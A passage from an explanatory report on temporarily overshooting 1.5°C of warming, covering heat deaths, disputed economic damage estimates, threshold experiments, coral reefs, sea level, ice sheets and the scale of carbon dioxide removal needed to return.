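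Regional temperatures can differ from the global average, however. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) used two climate models to compare overshoot with a world that settles at a steady temperature. The Atlantic current that carries heat northwards recovers slowly after peak warming, so the North Atlantic and, in one model, nearby parts of Europe first cool and later warm, against the global trend. A city's summers may therefore not return to their earlier temperatures when the global average does.

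Lowering temperatures after an overshoot would not undo the harm done during it. Germany's public health institute estimated about 15,800 heat-related deaths between 6 April and 16 August 2026, and Spain's monitoring system recorded 5,232 from mid-May through August, according to Caixin Global's *UN Warns Climate Overshoot Could Divert Funds From Energy Transition* (2026). Heat would have killed some of these people even without global warming.

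Suppose yearly harm equals the square of warming, and warming stays at 1.7°C for 30 years before dropping to 1.5°C. The extra harm is 2.89 − 2.25 = 0.64 units a year, or about 19 units over the 30 years. The drop returns yearly harm to 2.25 units but doesn't undo the harm already done. If warming stayed at 1.7°C for only 15 years, the extra harm would be half as large.

### Estimates of lost income

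Economists agree far less about lost income than climate scientists do about hot days. Much of the disagreement is about how long the damage from a hot year lasts. If heat lowers output only in the year it occurs, the economy recovers when temperatures fall, but if heat slows growth, the losses compound. If heat cut an economy's annual growth from 2% to 1.8%, the economy would be 0.2% smaller after one year than it would otherwise have been, and about 9% smaller after 50 years. Cooling would then restore the growth rate but would not return the economy to its former path.

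Structural models add up specific effects, such as lower crop yields and less productive workers. Most of them project a loss of less than 1% to 5% of world output at 3°C of warming, according to the MIT Climate Portal, though one allows for a gain of up to 3%. Statistical models compare past growth with past weather and can project much larger losses. Neal (2025) found that the projected loss in 2100 under very high emissions rises from about 11% to about 40% when a model includes weather around the world as well as each country's own. *Have Economists Been Underestimating the Cost of Climate Change* describes a study that estimated a loss of up to 30% for each degree of warming.

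One of the best-known high estimates came from Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), who reported in *Nature* in April 2024 that climate change would lower world income by 19% by mid-century, at a cost of 38 trillion dollars a year. They retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, after two published critiques (Retraction Watch, 2025).

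The first critique concerned Uzbekistan, whose economy appeared in the data to collapse by 90% in 2000 and rebound by 90% a decade later. Excluding Uzbekistan reduced the estimated loss from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100, according to Environmental Health News' *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*. In the second critique, Christof Schötz argued that the paper understated the uncertainty in its estimates, because economic growth in different regions moves together. He found that the results were no longer statistically significant after correcting for this.

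PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the Uzbek anomaly to a wrong currency conversion. The revised analysis puts the loss at 17% and widens the likely range from 11–29% to 6–31%. This revision had not been peer reviewed, and Schötz told Retraction Watch that it still ignores links between distant regions with similar economies. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) promised a resubmission. By then, a network of central banks had used the original paper to update its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

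The highest damage estimates also did poorly when tested against actual growth. In *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) added the damage that various models imply for 2011–2019 to the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts, which do not account for the coming weather. The best models reduced the average forecast error by at most about 6%. The most severe implied that several economies would shrink, but they did not. The researchers caution that this does not refute long-term projections. Combining the better models, they estimate that Europe's output in 2023 was about 1% lower than it would have been without any warming after 2010.

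In *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, Pielke (2026) alleges major errors in two papers by Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin on income lost to heatwaves, and calls for both papers to be retracted. He often criticizes this kind of research, but he has published his data and code, so others can check his claim.

Other researchers think the usual figures are too low. The social cost of carbon expresses the increment view as a price, the money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. *10 New Insights in Climate Science 2026/2027* (2026) concludes that more realistic climate models raise it by up to four times. According to Nature Asia (2026), a study by Marshall Burke and colleagues suggests that removing carbon works well against such damage only when people do it at the time of emission. Carbon dioxide removed 50 years after it was emitted can do harm throughout that time.

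In most of these estimates, income falls as the world warms, which is all the increment view requires. The estimates differ too much to establish how steeply it falls, or whether the tenth of a degree after 2°C costs more than the one after 1.5°C. The evidence that each further tenth does more harm than the last is much stronger for extreme heat than for income.

### Cooperation with and without a known threshold

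Someone can accept all this and still object that, without a threshold, governments have nothing to agree on. If 1.6°C is only slightly worse than 1.5°C, each country does best by letting the others make the cuts. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much a known threshold for danger helps cooperation.

In an experiment that didn't mention the climate, 400 students in Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1 for a common pool, and every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. A €0.10 chip therefore returned €0.50 to the group but only €0.05 to its buyer, so a selfish player would buy none. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost about €15. Before buying chips, players announced a nonbinding group target and a nonbinding personal pledge.

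When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, each player's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who trusted the others had no reason to cheat, because holding back one chip saved €1 but lost €15. In other groups, a computerised wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 after everyone had paid. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The chip cost its buyer €1 and was worth 20 cents to them, 15 from the lower risk and the usual 5, although it was worth €2 to the group as a whole.

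This is the same calculation that gave each tenth of a degree an expected loss of 0.1L. When players don't know exactly where the threshold is, every chip they contribute lowers the expected loss, but no longer by enough to make contributing worthwhile for each player.

Groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster in 18 of 20 games, and also knowing the exact size of the loss made no significant difference. In both failures, one player gave far less than promised. Among groups that did not know the threshold, disaster was certain in 16 of 20 games and at least 80% likely in the other four.

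*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) found that even slight uncertainty about a threshold could keep groups from avoiding danger. Four of ten groups removed the danger entirely when the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, and none did when it lay between 140 and 160. Theory predicts a drop between these two ranges. If the range is w chips wide, an extra chip is worth 15/w euros plus 5 cents to its buyer, which covers the €1 price only when w is below about 15.8. Climate scientists are nowhere near locating tipping points with comparable precision.

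*Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) is the closest test of a pure scale, because it added groups with no threshold. Those groups contributed 49 chips on average, compared with 77 for groups with an uncertain threshold and 151 for groups with a known one. Only the first figure is new evidence, since the other two match the 2012 results. It suggests that talk of dangerous tipping points does some good even when nobody knows where they are.

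Defenders of 1.5°C can reply that a limit may coordinate action without marking a cliff. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, writes that the goal "must now be approached from above", as Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* reports. A goal that governments can approach from either side is plainly not a cliff. The groups without a threshold partly support this reply. Of their members, 63% proposed the best target for the group, 100 chips, so agreeing on a number was easy. But two-thirds then gave less than they had pledged, and the average group reached only half the target.

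Unlike anonymous students playing a game once for pocket money, governments meet every year, can see who has fallen behind and can retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should stop relying on fear of a threshold and create penalties of their own. Their model is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, whose members restrict trade with countries that stay out. Governments could use 1.5°C to work out how much each should contribute, and similar penalties to make holding back worse for a country than contributing.

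## Coral reefs, ice and sea level, which may not recover when temperature falls

Days of extreme heat become rarer almost as soon as the planet cools, but coral reefs, ice sheets and sea level follow the temperature much less closely. A reef damaged in one hot summer needs years without another heatwave to regrow, and the sea keeps rising for centuries after warming peaks. The length of an overshoot can therefore matter as much to these systems as its peak temperature.

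### How repeated bleaching kills a reef

Hard corals are animals that build the stony base of a reef. Tiny algae living inside them supply most of their food and their colour. When the water is one or two degrees too warm, the algae produce toxic chemicals and the coral expels the algae (Hobson, 2026, *See How Much Corals Have Declined in Just 40 Years*). The coral turns white, which is why biologists call this bleaching. A bleached coral is still alive, but it can die if the heat lasts.

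Scientists measure heat strain on corals in degree heating weeks. They multiply the number of degrees the water is above the usual temperature of the warmest month by the number of weeks it stays there. Four weeks at 29°C, on a reef whose warmest month averages 28°C, make four degree heating weeks. Pearce-Kelly, Altieri and colleagues (2025) report in *Considerations for determining warm-water coral reef tipping points* that mass bleaching occurs at about 8 to 12 degree heating weeks. They count a reef as collapsed when live coral covers less than about 10% of it and fails to recover for a decade.

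The danger of coral bleaching is that another event comes before the coral has regrown, since a single event rarely does that much damage. Suppose that each event kills 8% of a region's coral and that the survivors regrow by 1% a year. With ten years between events, the coral just about recovers each time. With five years between them, the region ends each cycle with about 3% less coral than it started with, and after 50 years it has lost more than a quarter.

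*Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (2026), from the Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network, combines 87,299 surveys made between 1980 and 2024. Hard coral covered 30.2% of the reef surface on average from 1980 to 2009 and 25.8% in 2024. Most of the loss came during four global bleaching events, which removed 6.5%, 9.9%, 6.6% and 8.9% of the coral then alive. The last figure is incomplete because the fourth event continued into 2025, after the surveys ended.

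Coral also grew back between these events. The third event had reduced cover by 6.6%, and in the two years after it ended in 2017, cover rose by about 6%. That brought cover back to about 99% of its level before the event, but reefs had still not made up the larger loss of 2010. Large disturbances used to strike about once a decade and now come every four to six years in many regions. In GCRMN's simulations, coral declines continually when they strike more than once a decade.

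Manuel González Rivero, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Ocean Temperatures Rise, Coral Reefs Face Closing Window for Recovery*, expects the 2026 El Niño to shorten the time between heatwaves to little more than a year for many reefs. He describes the result as a step-by-step decline.

### Whether reefs have passed a tipping point

In October 2025 Tim Lenton, who led the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, told the news agency AFP that he was "almost certain" that warm-water reefs had crossed their tipping point (Perry, 2025, *World's coral reefs crossing survival limit*). The report puts that point at 1.2°C of global warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C. Human-caused warming is already 1.37°C, which is above the central estimate but within the range. University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025 Summary* (2025) makes a weaker claim than Lenton's, that "regional tipping is likely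 underway".

Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* goes further, giving reefs a greater than 99% chance of tipping even if warming reaches 1.5°C and never exceeds it. Projections of coral loss support this assessment. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues, who endorse the 1.2°C figure, cite estimates of 70 to 90% loss at 1.5°C and 99% at 2°C. Finer-scale models project losses of 95% or more at 1.5°C.

Noam Vogt-Vincent, an Earth scientist at Oxford, disputes how scientists arrive at such numbers. In *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable* (2026), he points out that degree heating weeks compare the future ocean with a fixed past temperature, which amounts to assuming that corals cannot adapt. Eight weeks at 29°C count as eight degree heating weeks if corals begin to suffer at 28°C, but only four if they have adapted to tolerate 28.5°C. Corals already survive heat that killed many of them half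 a century ago. When he and his colleagues included evolution in their models, reefs could begin to recover in the second half of this century if warming stayed within 2°C.

Much therefore depends on how fast corals can adapt. The sea surface over reefs warmed by 0.81°C between 1985 and 2025, or about 0.2°C per decade, so corals would have to gain heat tolerance at roughly that rate to keep the strain constant. Vogt-Vincent is hopeful about corals in the Indian and Pacific oceans but much less so about those in the Atlantic. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues accept that the measure may need adjusting for adaptation, but they expect the threshold to be even lower once scientists fully account for pollution, disease, acidification and the ocean's delayed warming.

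The two sides also use "tipping point" differently. In the strict sense, it means a change that sustains itself. Coral deaths alone don't meet that definition, because each loss so far has followed a new burst of heat. Something must also stop the coral from returning when the heat eases, often seaweed, which takes over the bare rock and leaves young corals nowhere to settle. Seaweed dominates many Caribbean reefs, where coral cover has fallen by 43%. Worldwide, seaweed has increased by 44% but still covers only 6.8% of reefs, which GCRMN does not regard as a sign of irreversible change.

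GCRMN states that reefs "have not crossed a point of no return". Its surveys show that coral can still regrow, but not how it will respond to another half a degree of warming. They also understate the long-term loss, because many reefs were already in poor condition before 1980. Vogt-Vincent puts coral cover in the late twentieth century at half its historical level. There is good evidence that reefs will decline severely as the world warms, which both sides expect, and that some regions have already tipped. The evidence for a single global tipping point at 1.2°C is much weaker.

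### What reefs would need to recover

Reefs most need longer gaps between heatwaves. Global Tipping Points argues that this requires bringing warming back below 1.2°C after as short an overshoot as possible, and eventually to 1°C. Going from 1.5 to 1.2°C would take about 660 billion tonnes of net carbon dioxide removal, equal to nearly 16 years of present emissions. According to Vogt-Vincent, reefs could start to recover at a much higher temperature, provided warming stopped soon enough for corals to adapt through evolution.

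A return to 1.5°C might do little for coral reefs. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which coral survival was nearly the same whether warming stayed at 2°C or peaked there and then fell to 1.5°C. If heatwaves at 1.5°C are already too frequent for most reefs, cooling to that level would not give them enough time to regrow.

In the meantime, cleaner water and limits on fishing make reefs more likely to recover. Fishing limits help because fish that graze on seaweed keep space open for young corals. GCRMN finds that reefs under less local pressure withstand heat better and recover from it more fully, but warns that local measures can't substitute for cutting emissions. Coral cover is 43% higher than in 1980–2009 in the western Indian Ocean and 16% higher in South Asia, though both regions started from an already degraded state.

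Reefs that grow back may differ from today's. Oceanographic Magazine's *Vive la resilient* describes a possible future of smaller, flatter reefs dominated by heat-tolerant species, and calls this "change, not collapse". Such reefs could still support fishing and protect coasts. The specialists who announced the tipping point applied a harder test, which was whether reefs that work as they do now would survive "at meaningful scale". Flatter reefs could fail that test and still be well worth having.

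### Why the sea keeps rising

Sea level rises faster at higher temperatures, because the ocean absorbs more heat and expands, and glaciers and ice sheets melt faster. Lowering the temperature slows the rise but does not reverse the rise that has already happened. The sea also keeps rising, because the deep ocean and the ice take centuries to adjust.

Schleussner and colleagues estimated how much an overshoot adds to sea-level rise. They used projections to the year 2300 from a 2018 study led by Matthias Mengel, who ran many emission paths through a simple climate model and then through a model that adds up the separate causes of sea-level rise. All the paths keep warming below 2°C. In one set, emissions of all greenhouse gases reach net zero and stay there, so the temperature slowly falls after its peak. In the other, only carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, and the temperature stays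 near its peak.

For the paths with falling temperatures, Schleussner and colleagues compared the number of years above 1.5°C with the sea level in 2300. The central estimates lie close to a straight line:

sea-level rise by 2300 (cm) ≈ 80 + 0.4 × years above 1.5°C

An overshoot lasting 60 years would add 0.4 × 60 = 24 cm, for a total of about 104 cm. Cutting the overshoot to 30 years would reduce the rise by 12 cm. The sea would rise by about 80 cm even with no overshoot, so most of the rise in this example comes from warming up to 1.5°C. The uncertainty is also much larger than the 12 cm difference between the two overshoots. The researchers give a 5% chance that the rise will exceed about three times the central estimate, or roughly 3 metres for the 60-year overshoot.

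If the temperature falls by even 0.03 to 0.04°C per decade after its peak, the sea rises about 40 cm less by 2300 than if the temperature stays at the peak. In the upper part of the range, it rises about 1.5 metres less. This cooling does not return the sea to its earlier level, but it gives people longer to prepare for the rise that still comes.

Schleussner and colleagues warn that the straight line may depend on the paths they used. In all of them, governments delay action and then cut emissions steadily, and the temperature later falls at about the same rate, so a longer overshoot is nearly always a higher one too. At 0.035°C per decade, 60 years of cooling lowers the temperature by about 0.2°C, and the formula can't separate the effect of those 60 years from the effect of the extra 0.2°C. If warming peaked at 2°C but then fell quickly enough to spend only 60 years above 1.5°C, the sea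 would probably rise more than the formula predicts.

Most adaptation plans look ahead 30 years or less, so a fall in temperature after 2070 doesn't affect them, and Schleussner and colleagues advise governments to prepare for the peak. Planning for sea level rise is an exception, because a coastal city that builds for the next two centuries has to consider how long an overshoot might last.

### Carbon from thawing ground

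Permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, and northern peat bogs hold large amounts of old plant matter. When these soils warm, microbes break down the plant matter and release carbon dioxide and methane, which warm the planet further. Schleussner and colleagues ran the same emission paths through models of both, converted the methane to its carbon dioxide equivalent, and applied the usual ratio between emissions and warming.

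Each 100 years of overshoot adds about 0.02°C to the global temperature in 2300 (0.04°C at the upper end of the range), so a 60-year overshoot would add about 0.012°C. Cancelling the warming from a century of overshoot would require removing about 44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than people now emit in a year. As with sea level, a slow decline in temperature after the peak would avoid a similar amount of warming.

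These numbers are small, and on this evidence thawing ground would make it only a little harder to return to 1.5°C. The same caveat about the straight line applies. Schleussner and colleagues also caution that the large climate models used to calibrate simpler ones may miss abrupt releases of carbon from permafrost, peat and burning forests. Missing these releases would matter most in a high overshoot, when people would already have the most carbon dioxide to remove.

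### Why a brief overshoot can spare an ice sheet

The straight line for sea level leaves out the possibility that an ice sheet tips. According to the University of Exeter's summary, ice sheets and other slow systems can withstand a temporary overshoot of their tipping point, but even a short overshoot can tip a fast system.

The sinking surface of an ice sheet shows how this works. Suppose that the surface stands 300 metres above the height at which melting would continue even after the air had cooled again. During an overshoot, it sinks by half a metre a year. The ice sheet then has 600 years before cooling comes too late:

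time available = margin ÷ yearly loss = 300 ÷ 0.5 = 600 years

After a 60-year overshoot, the surface has sunk by 30 metres, a tenth of the margin. If the temperature then falls below the critical level, the ice sheet survives, though the meltwater is already in the sea. A hotter overshoot would leave less time. If the surface sank by 2 metres a year, the margin would last 150 years. A fast system might use up its margin in ten years, so the same 60-year overshoot would tip it 50 years before the cooling came.

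Coral is among the faster systems to respond, since bleaching can kill it within weeks or months. Peak temperature matters most for fast systems, while slow ones depend more on how long the overshoot lasts and the temperature at which the world settles. An ice sheet that can withstand 600 years above its critical temperature will still tip if the overshoot keeps it there for 700.

A return to 1.5°C may not be enough to save the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. The Exeter summary puts their likely tipping points at around 1.5°C, and reports with high confidence that both have been at risk since at least 1°C. If Greenland's tipping point were 1.3°C, a world that returned to 1.5°C and stayed there would still lose the ice sheet, though more slowly. The report therefore recommends bringing warming below 1.5°C before 2100 and below 1°C in the longer run. Tipping can also make it harder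 to bring temperatures back down, because most of the systems at risk of tipping would add to global warming once they had tipped.

### What models show for the Atlantic circulation

It is harder to say whether the Atlantic circulation would recover. It carries warm surface water north, where in winter the water cools, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. Fresh water from rain and melting ice makes the surface water less dense and can weaken this sinking. If the circulation collapsed, winters in north-western Europe would become much harsher and the West African monsoon would weaken.

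Global Tipping Points reports that in many of the latest global climate models, the deep winter mixing that drives this sinking collapses before 2050, and the circulation then declines to a weak state. The report does not rule out that the circulation has already passed a tipping point, but it stresses that ocean records are short and that climate models have known biases.

The overshoot experiments of Schleussner and colleagues are more encouraging. In one of their two models, warming peaked at 3°C before returning to 1.5°C, a far larger overshoot than governments now discuss. The circulation recovered about 100 years after the peak and became stronger than in a comparison run that never exceeded 1.5°C, so the weakening looks long but temporary. But neither model included extra meltwater from Greenland, which could prevent recovery, so the result may be too optimistic.

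Estimates of the critical temperature also differ widely. The Exeter summary places it at around 2°C. A 2022 review gave a range of 1.4 to 8°C, with low confidence. In at least one climate model, there may be no fixed critical temperature, because the circulation collapses in some runs but not others under identical greenhouse gas emissions.

### Whether to speak of tipping points at all

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) cite that last result in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, which argues that the term "tipping point" covers too many different things. Ice sheets amplify their own loss, but not abruptly on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice, which scientists once proposed as the first climate tipping point, shrinks in proportion to warming. Other writers have applied the term to migration, electric cars and food waste. Kopp and colleagues would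 prefer scientists to specify whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying, and to describe the least understood dangers as "potential surprises".

Kopp and colleagues also doubt that the phrase "tipping point" moves people to act. Climate scientists adopted it in the 2000s partly to convey urgency, after Malcolm Gladwell's book *The Tipping Point* had made it popular. But voters and governments tend to respond to crises they can see, such as a flood or a heatwave, and a tipping point is hard to recognise even while a system is passing it. Like Hulme, they fear that people will lose trust in scientists if the world passes 1.5°C and no catastrophe follows.

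There is little evidence for these effects, as they partly acknowledge by calling several of their claims hypotheses to test. A British survey found that people were less aware of tipping points than of climate change in general and more doubtful that society could respond to them effectively. An experiment described climate change to some people as steady and to others as having tipping points, and found no significant difference in how controllable the two groups thought it was. Barrett and Dannenberg's games suggest the opposite effect, since groups facing a threshold at an unknown point contributed more than groups facing none.

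People who emphasize tipping points think that counting every increment equally is too vague. Throp and Laybourn (2023), in *Global warming*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, write that each degree matters but that the ones that trigger tipping points "are more important than others". They want governments to choose which tipping points to avoid and set their targets accordingly. Their colleague Tim Benton makes a narrower claim in *Whether 1.5°C is ‘alive’ or ‘dead’* (Benton 2023). He argues that 1.5°C matters because the world may cross critical tipping points beyond it, and he mentions a cluster between 1.5 and 2°C, "with considerable uncertainty".

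The two positions are compatible as statements about the physical world. If an ice sheet tips at 1.63°C, the tenth of a degree that includes 1.63 does far more harm than the tenths on either side, as Throp and Laybourn believe. But if nobody knows where the tipping point is, the expected harm is spread over every tenth where it might lie. Kopp and colleagues can therefore also be right that, as far as anybody can tell, no particular level separates a dangerous climate from a catastrophic one.

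How much the difference matters depends on how wide the uncertainty is. If every level from 1.4 to 8°C is equally likely to be the critical one for the Atlantic circulation, each tenth of a degree adds a 1.5% chance of triggering the collapse. If the range is instead 1.5 to 2°C, each tenth within it adds a 20% chance, and warming outside it adds none. A government would then have good reason to make a special effort to limit warming between 1.5 and 2°C, even without knowing the exact critical level. The evidence may justify giving some increments extra weight in this way for ice sheets, but it does not yet do so for the Atlantic circulation.

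The positions conflict over targets. A government can't set its target just below a tipping point that scientists can locate only to within several degrees, so Kopp and colleagues have the better case for treating 1.5°C as a benchmark for limiting total harm. Throp and Laybourn's practical advice doesn't depend on known thresholds either. They want emissions to reach net zero quickly and then go below it, so that temperatures fall. Kopp and colleagues also want risk to stop growing and eventually fall.

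How long temperatures stay high also matters, and research on tipping points has made this clearer than the slogan that every fraction of a degree matters. The Exeter summary states that the risk rises with every 0.1°C "and every year" above 1.5°C. The increment view can easily accommodate this by counting years as well as tenths of a degree. The sea-level results would require it to do so even if no ice sheet had a tipping point.

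Coral reefs are already a test case for the fear that strong language will backfire. In October 2025, Science Media Centre Spain published *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return*. Pep Canadell, who directs the Global Carbon Project, commented there that the damage was growing every year, whatever one counted as a tipping point. Ten months later, the monitoring network wrote that reefs had not passed a point of no return. Vogt-Vincent, McManus and Toonen warn in *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*, the journal version of their argument, that overconfident predictions damage trust in scientists and make conservation less likely. The specialists who made the tipping-point claim had evidently foreseen this problem. In their list of questions and answers, they address whether conservation should now stop and reply that reefs need it more than ever.

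## Carbon dioxide removal as the means of return

Coral reefs, ice sheets and coastal cities would fare better if the temperature fell after its peak than if it stayed at it. Cuts in methane can lower the temperature somewhat, but a larger fall requires decades of net-negative emissions, which people have not yet achieved in any year.

### How removal lowers the temperature

Carbon dioxide absorbs heat travelling from the ground to space. When the air contains less of the gas, more heat escapes, and the surface is cooler than it would otherwise be.

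Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide lowers the amount in the air by a tonne at first, but over decades the reduction shrinks to about half a tonne. Forests and the ocean have taken up about half of the carbon dioxide people emitted, because its rising concentration drove more of it into leaves and seawater. When the concentration falls, they take up less and eventually release some of what they hold. The ratio of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes already includes this effect, because it relates temperature to everything people emit or remove, regardless of how much stays in the air.

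The temperature falls only once removal exceeds the emissions that remain:

net removal = gross removal − remaining emissions

Some emissions are very hard to eliminate. *Experts* (Keating, 2026), an account of a conference of removal researchers in Milan, gives aviation and agriculture as examples. Reisinger and colleagues point out that removal must also outweigh other long-lived greenhouse gases, such as the nitrous oxide that escapes from fertilised fields. Suppose these remaining emissions are together equivalent to 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The first 4 billion tonnes of removal would then only hold the temperature steady. A net removal of 5 billion tonnes would require removing 9 billion, and a net removal of 10 billion would require removing 14 billion.

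### How long a return would take

Cooling by a tenth of a degree takes about 220 billion tonnes of net carbon dioxide removal, so going from 1.8 to 1.5°C takes about 660 billion tonnes. How long this takes depends on the yearly rate of removal.

| Net removal per year | Return from 1.7°C | Return from 1.8°C | Return from 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 billion tonnes | 200 years | 300 years | 500 years |
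| 5 billion tonnes | 88 years | 132 years | 220 years |
| 10 billion tonnes | 44 years | 66 years | 110 years |

The top row uses the amount of carbon dioxide people remove today, only to give a sense of scale. The world's net emissions figure of 42 billion tonnes a year already takes that removal into account, so it slows warming a little but does not lower the temperature.

If net removal of 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year began in 2050, warming would return to 1.5°C from 1.7°C in 2094, but from 1.8°C only in 2116. Returning from 1.8°C by 2100 would require net removal of 13.2 billion tonnes every year from 2050, nearly a third of what people now emit. A real programme would grow slowly, so it would have to remove more than that in its later years.

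The task may be somewhat easier than this suggests. Further methane cuts after 2050 would provide part of the cooling, and each tenth of a degree they contribute would reduce the removal needed by 220 billion tonnes. UNEP's lowest path also has a 66% chance of keeping the peak to 1.7–1.8°C, so the median peak must be lower, which would leave less than 0.2 to 0.3°C to reverse.

How much people have to remove depends on how far they overspend the carbon budget. Whatever they emit beyond the remaining 130 billion tonnes has to come out again:

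net removal needed ≈ emissions until net zero − 130 billion tonnes

If emissions fell in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year to zero in 2050, they would total 42 × 25 ÷ 2 = 525 billion tonnes. People would then have to remove about 395 billion tonnes, and warming would peak at just under 1.7°C. This is close to the lowest peak that specialists still think possible. Sundvor (2026) puts that lowest peak at about 1.7°C in *10 Years after the Paris Agreement*. Climate Analytics, a research institute that advises vulnerable countries, gives the same figure in *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary*.

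If governments instead hold emissions at 42 billion tonnes a year for five more years before starting the same 25-year decline, the peak would rise to almost 1.8°C and the carbon debt would grow by 210 billion tonnes. Removing that extra carbon dioxide at a net 10 billion tonnes a year would take 21 years.

### Methods, cost and permanence

Researchers call forestry and soil management conventional removal, and nearly everything else novel. The costs in the table are ranges from the IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation. For the novel methods, they are mostly estimates of what removing a tonne of carbon dioxide might cost once an industry exists. Operators of early direct air capture plants have charged far more.

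| Method | How it works | Dollars per tonne | How long the carbon stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and restored forests | Trees turn carbon dioxide into wood | 0–240 | Decades to centuries, if the forest survives |
| Biochar | People heat plant waste with little oxygen and dig the charcoal into soil | 10–345 | Much of it for centuries |
| Bioenergy with carbon capture | Power stations burn plants, catch the carbon dioxide and pump it underground | 15–400 | Thousands of years |
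| Enhanced rock weathering | Farmers spread crushed rock, which reacts with carbon dioxide in rainwater | 50–200 | Thousands of years |
| Direct air capture | Machines filter carbon dioxide from the air and operators pump it underground | 100–300 | Thousands of years |

The cheapest removal is also the least secure. Some conventional projects cost less than 10 dollars a tonne, Keating reports, but a fire can return decades of stored carbon to the air in a week. In a model that Barbara Saget of the Paris School of Economics presented at the Milan conference, forests lose more carbon to fires and other disturbances as they store more, and a rising share of new growth only replaces those losses. Warming increases the risk of such losses, so an overshoot makes forests a less reliable means of ending it.

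Forests also need land that farmers use for food. SRM360 cites a UNEP estimate that a century of dedicated planting and better forest management would lower the temperature by only a tenth of a degree, even if fossil fuel emissions fell to zero and all deforestation ended today. A return from 1.7 or 1.8°C within this century therefore depends on methods that hardly exist yet.

### What people remove now and what they have promised

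People remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 99.9% of it by conventional methods. According to *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the third *State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* report, novel methods removed about 2 million tonnes in 2025, which is as much as people emit in 25 minutes.

Lamb and colleagues added up the carbon dioxide removal in national pledges and compared the total with scenarios in which governments immediately start cutting emissions as steeply as they can.

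| Billion tonnes removed per year | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National pledges | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Most ambitious scenarios (median) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Gap, after rounding | 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

In the median scenario, people remove a gross total of 841 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2023 and 2100. This would cool the planet by almost 0.4°C if all of it were net removal, but much of it only offsets continuing emissions.

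Novel methods supply about 380 billion tonnes of that total. If none of it came before 2050, they would have to remove an average of 7.6 billion tonnes a year from then until 2100, which is 3,800 times the present amount. Reaching that rate would take about twelve doublings, or 24 years if the industry doubled every two years. Eos reports that removal would have to grow faster than solar power did. Solar panels, though, produce electricity, which households want to buy. Steve Smith of the University of Oxford compares carbon removal with sewage treatment, which benefits everyone but which few people would fund voluntarily.

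The gap is a minimum estimate, because Lamb and colleagues used each country's most ambitious pledge and assumed that governments will also make the steep emission cuts. The gap for 2050 widened by about 0.7 billion tonnes when Lamb and colleagues stopped counting the net-zero pledge of the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

The gap is also very uncertain. Governments usually pledge a level of net emissions, so analysts have to infer how much removal they intend. Indonesia's 2025 pledge starts from land-use emissions of 221 million tonnes in 2019, while the inventory Indonesia submitted less than a year earlier gives 819 million for the same year. That difference alone is about twice the global gap for 2030.

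Estimates of forest removal are also imprecise. Clemens Schwingshackl of LMU Munich told the Milan conference that the two main methods are uncertain by 20% and 30%. On 2.2 billion tonnes, that is an uncertainty of at least 440 million tonnes, more than 200 times what novel methods remove. For the next few years, governments could therefore appear to close the gap by revising their forest statistics.

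### Why the temperature may fall less than planned

Even if people remove exactly as much carbon dioxide as they intend, the climate may respond differently from the central estimate. Schleussner and colleagues used 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, each with a different but plausible response to the same emissions, to estimate how much net removal would return warming to 1.5°C by 2100 in each version.

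The carbon budget shows why the answers vary so much. Take the straight-line path to net zero in 2050, with its 525 billion tonnes of emissions, and change only the ratio between emissions and warming, within its likely range:

- At 0.27°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, about 370 billion tonnes remain in the budget for 1.5°C, and people must later remove about 150 billion.
- At the central 0.45°C, 130 billion remain, and the debt is about 395 billion.
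- At 0.63°C, only some 30 billion remain, and the debt is about 490 billion.

The same policy can therefore leave three times as much carbon dioxide to remove under one plausible climate sensitivity as under another, and nobody will know which is right until the warming has happened. The IPCC's overshoot classes don't show this difference because they describe the central estimate of warming, and a more sensitive planet would warm much more.

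Protecting against such outcomes might require the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, or close to 10 billion a year after 2050, according to a WordDisk article about the research. The researchers also could not rule out continued warming after carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero. Reversing the 0.3°C that Reisinger and colleagues allow for would require removing another 660 billion tonnes, more than the whole debt in any of the three cases above.

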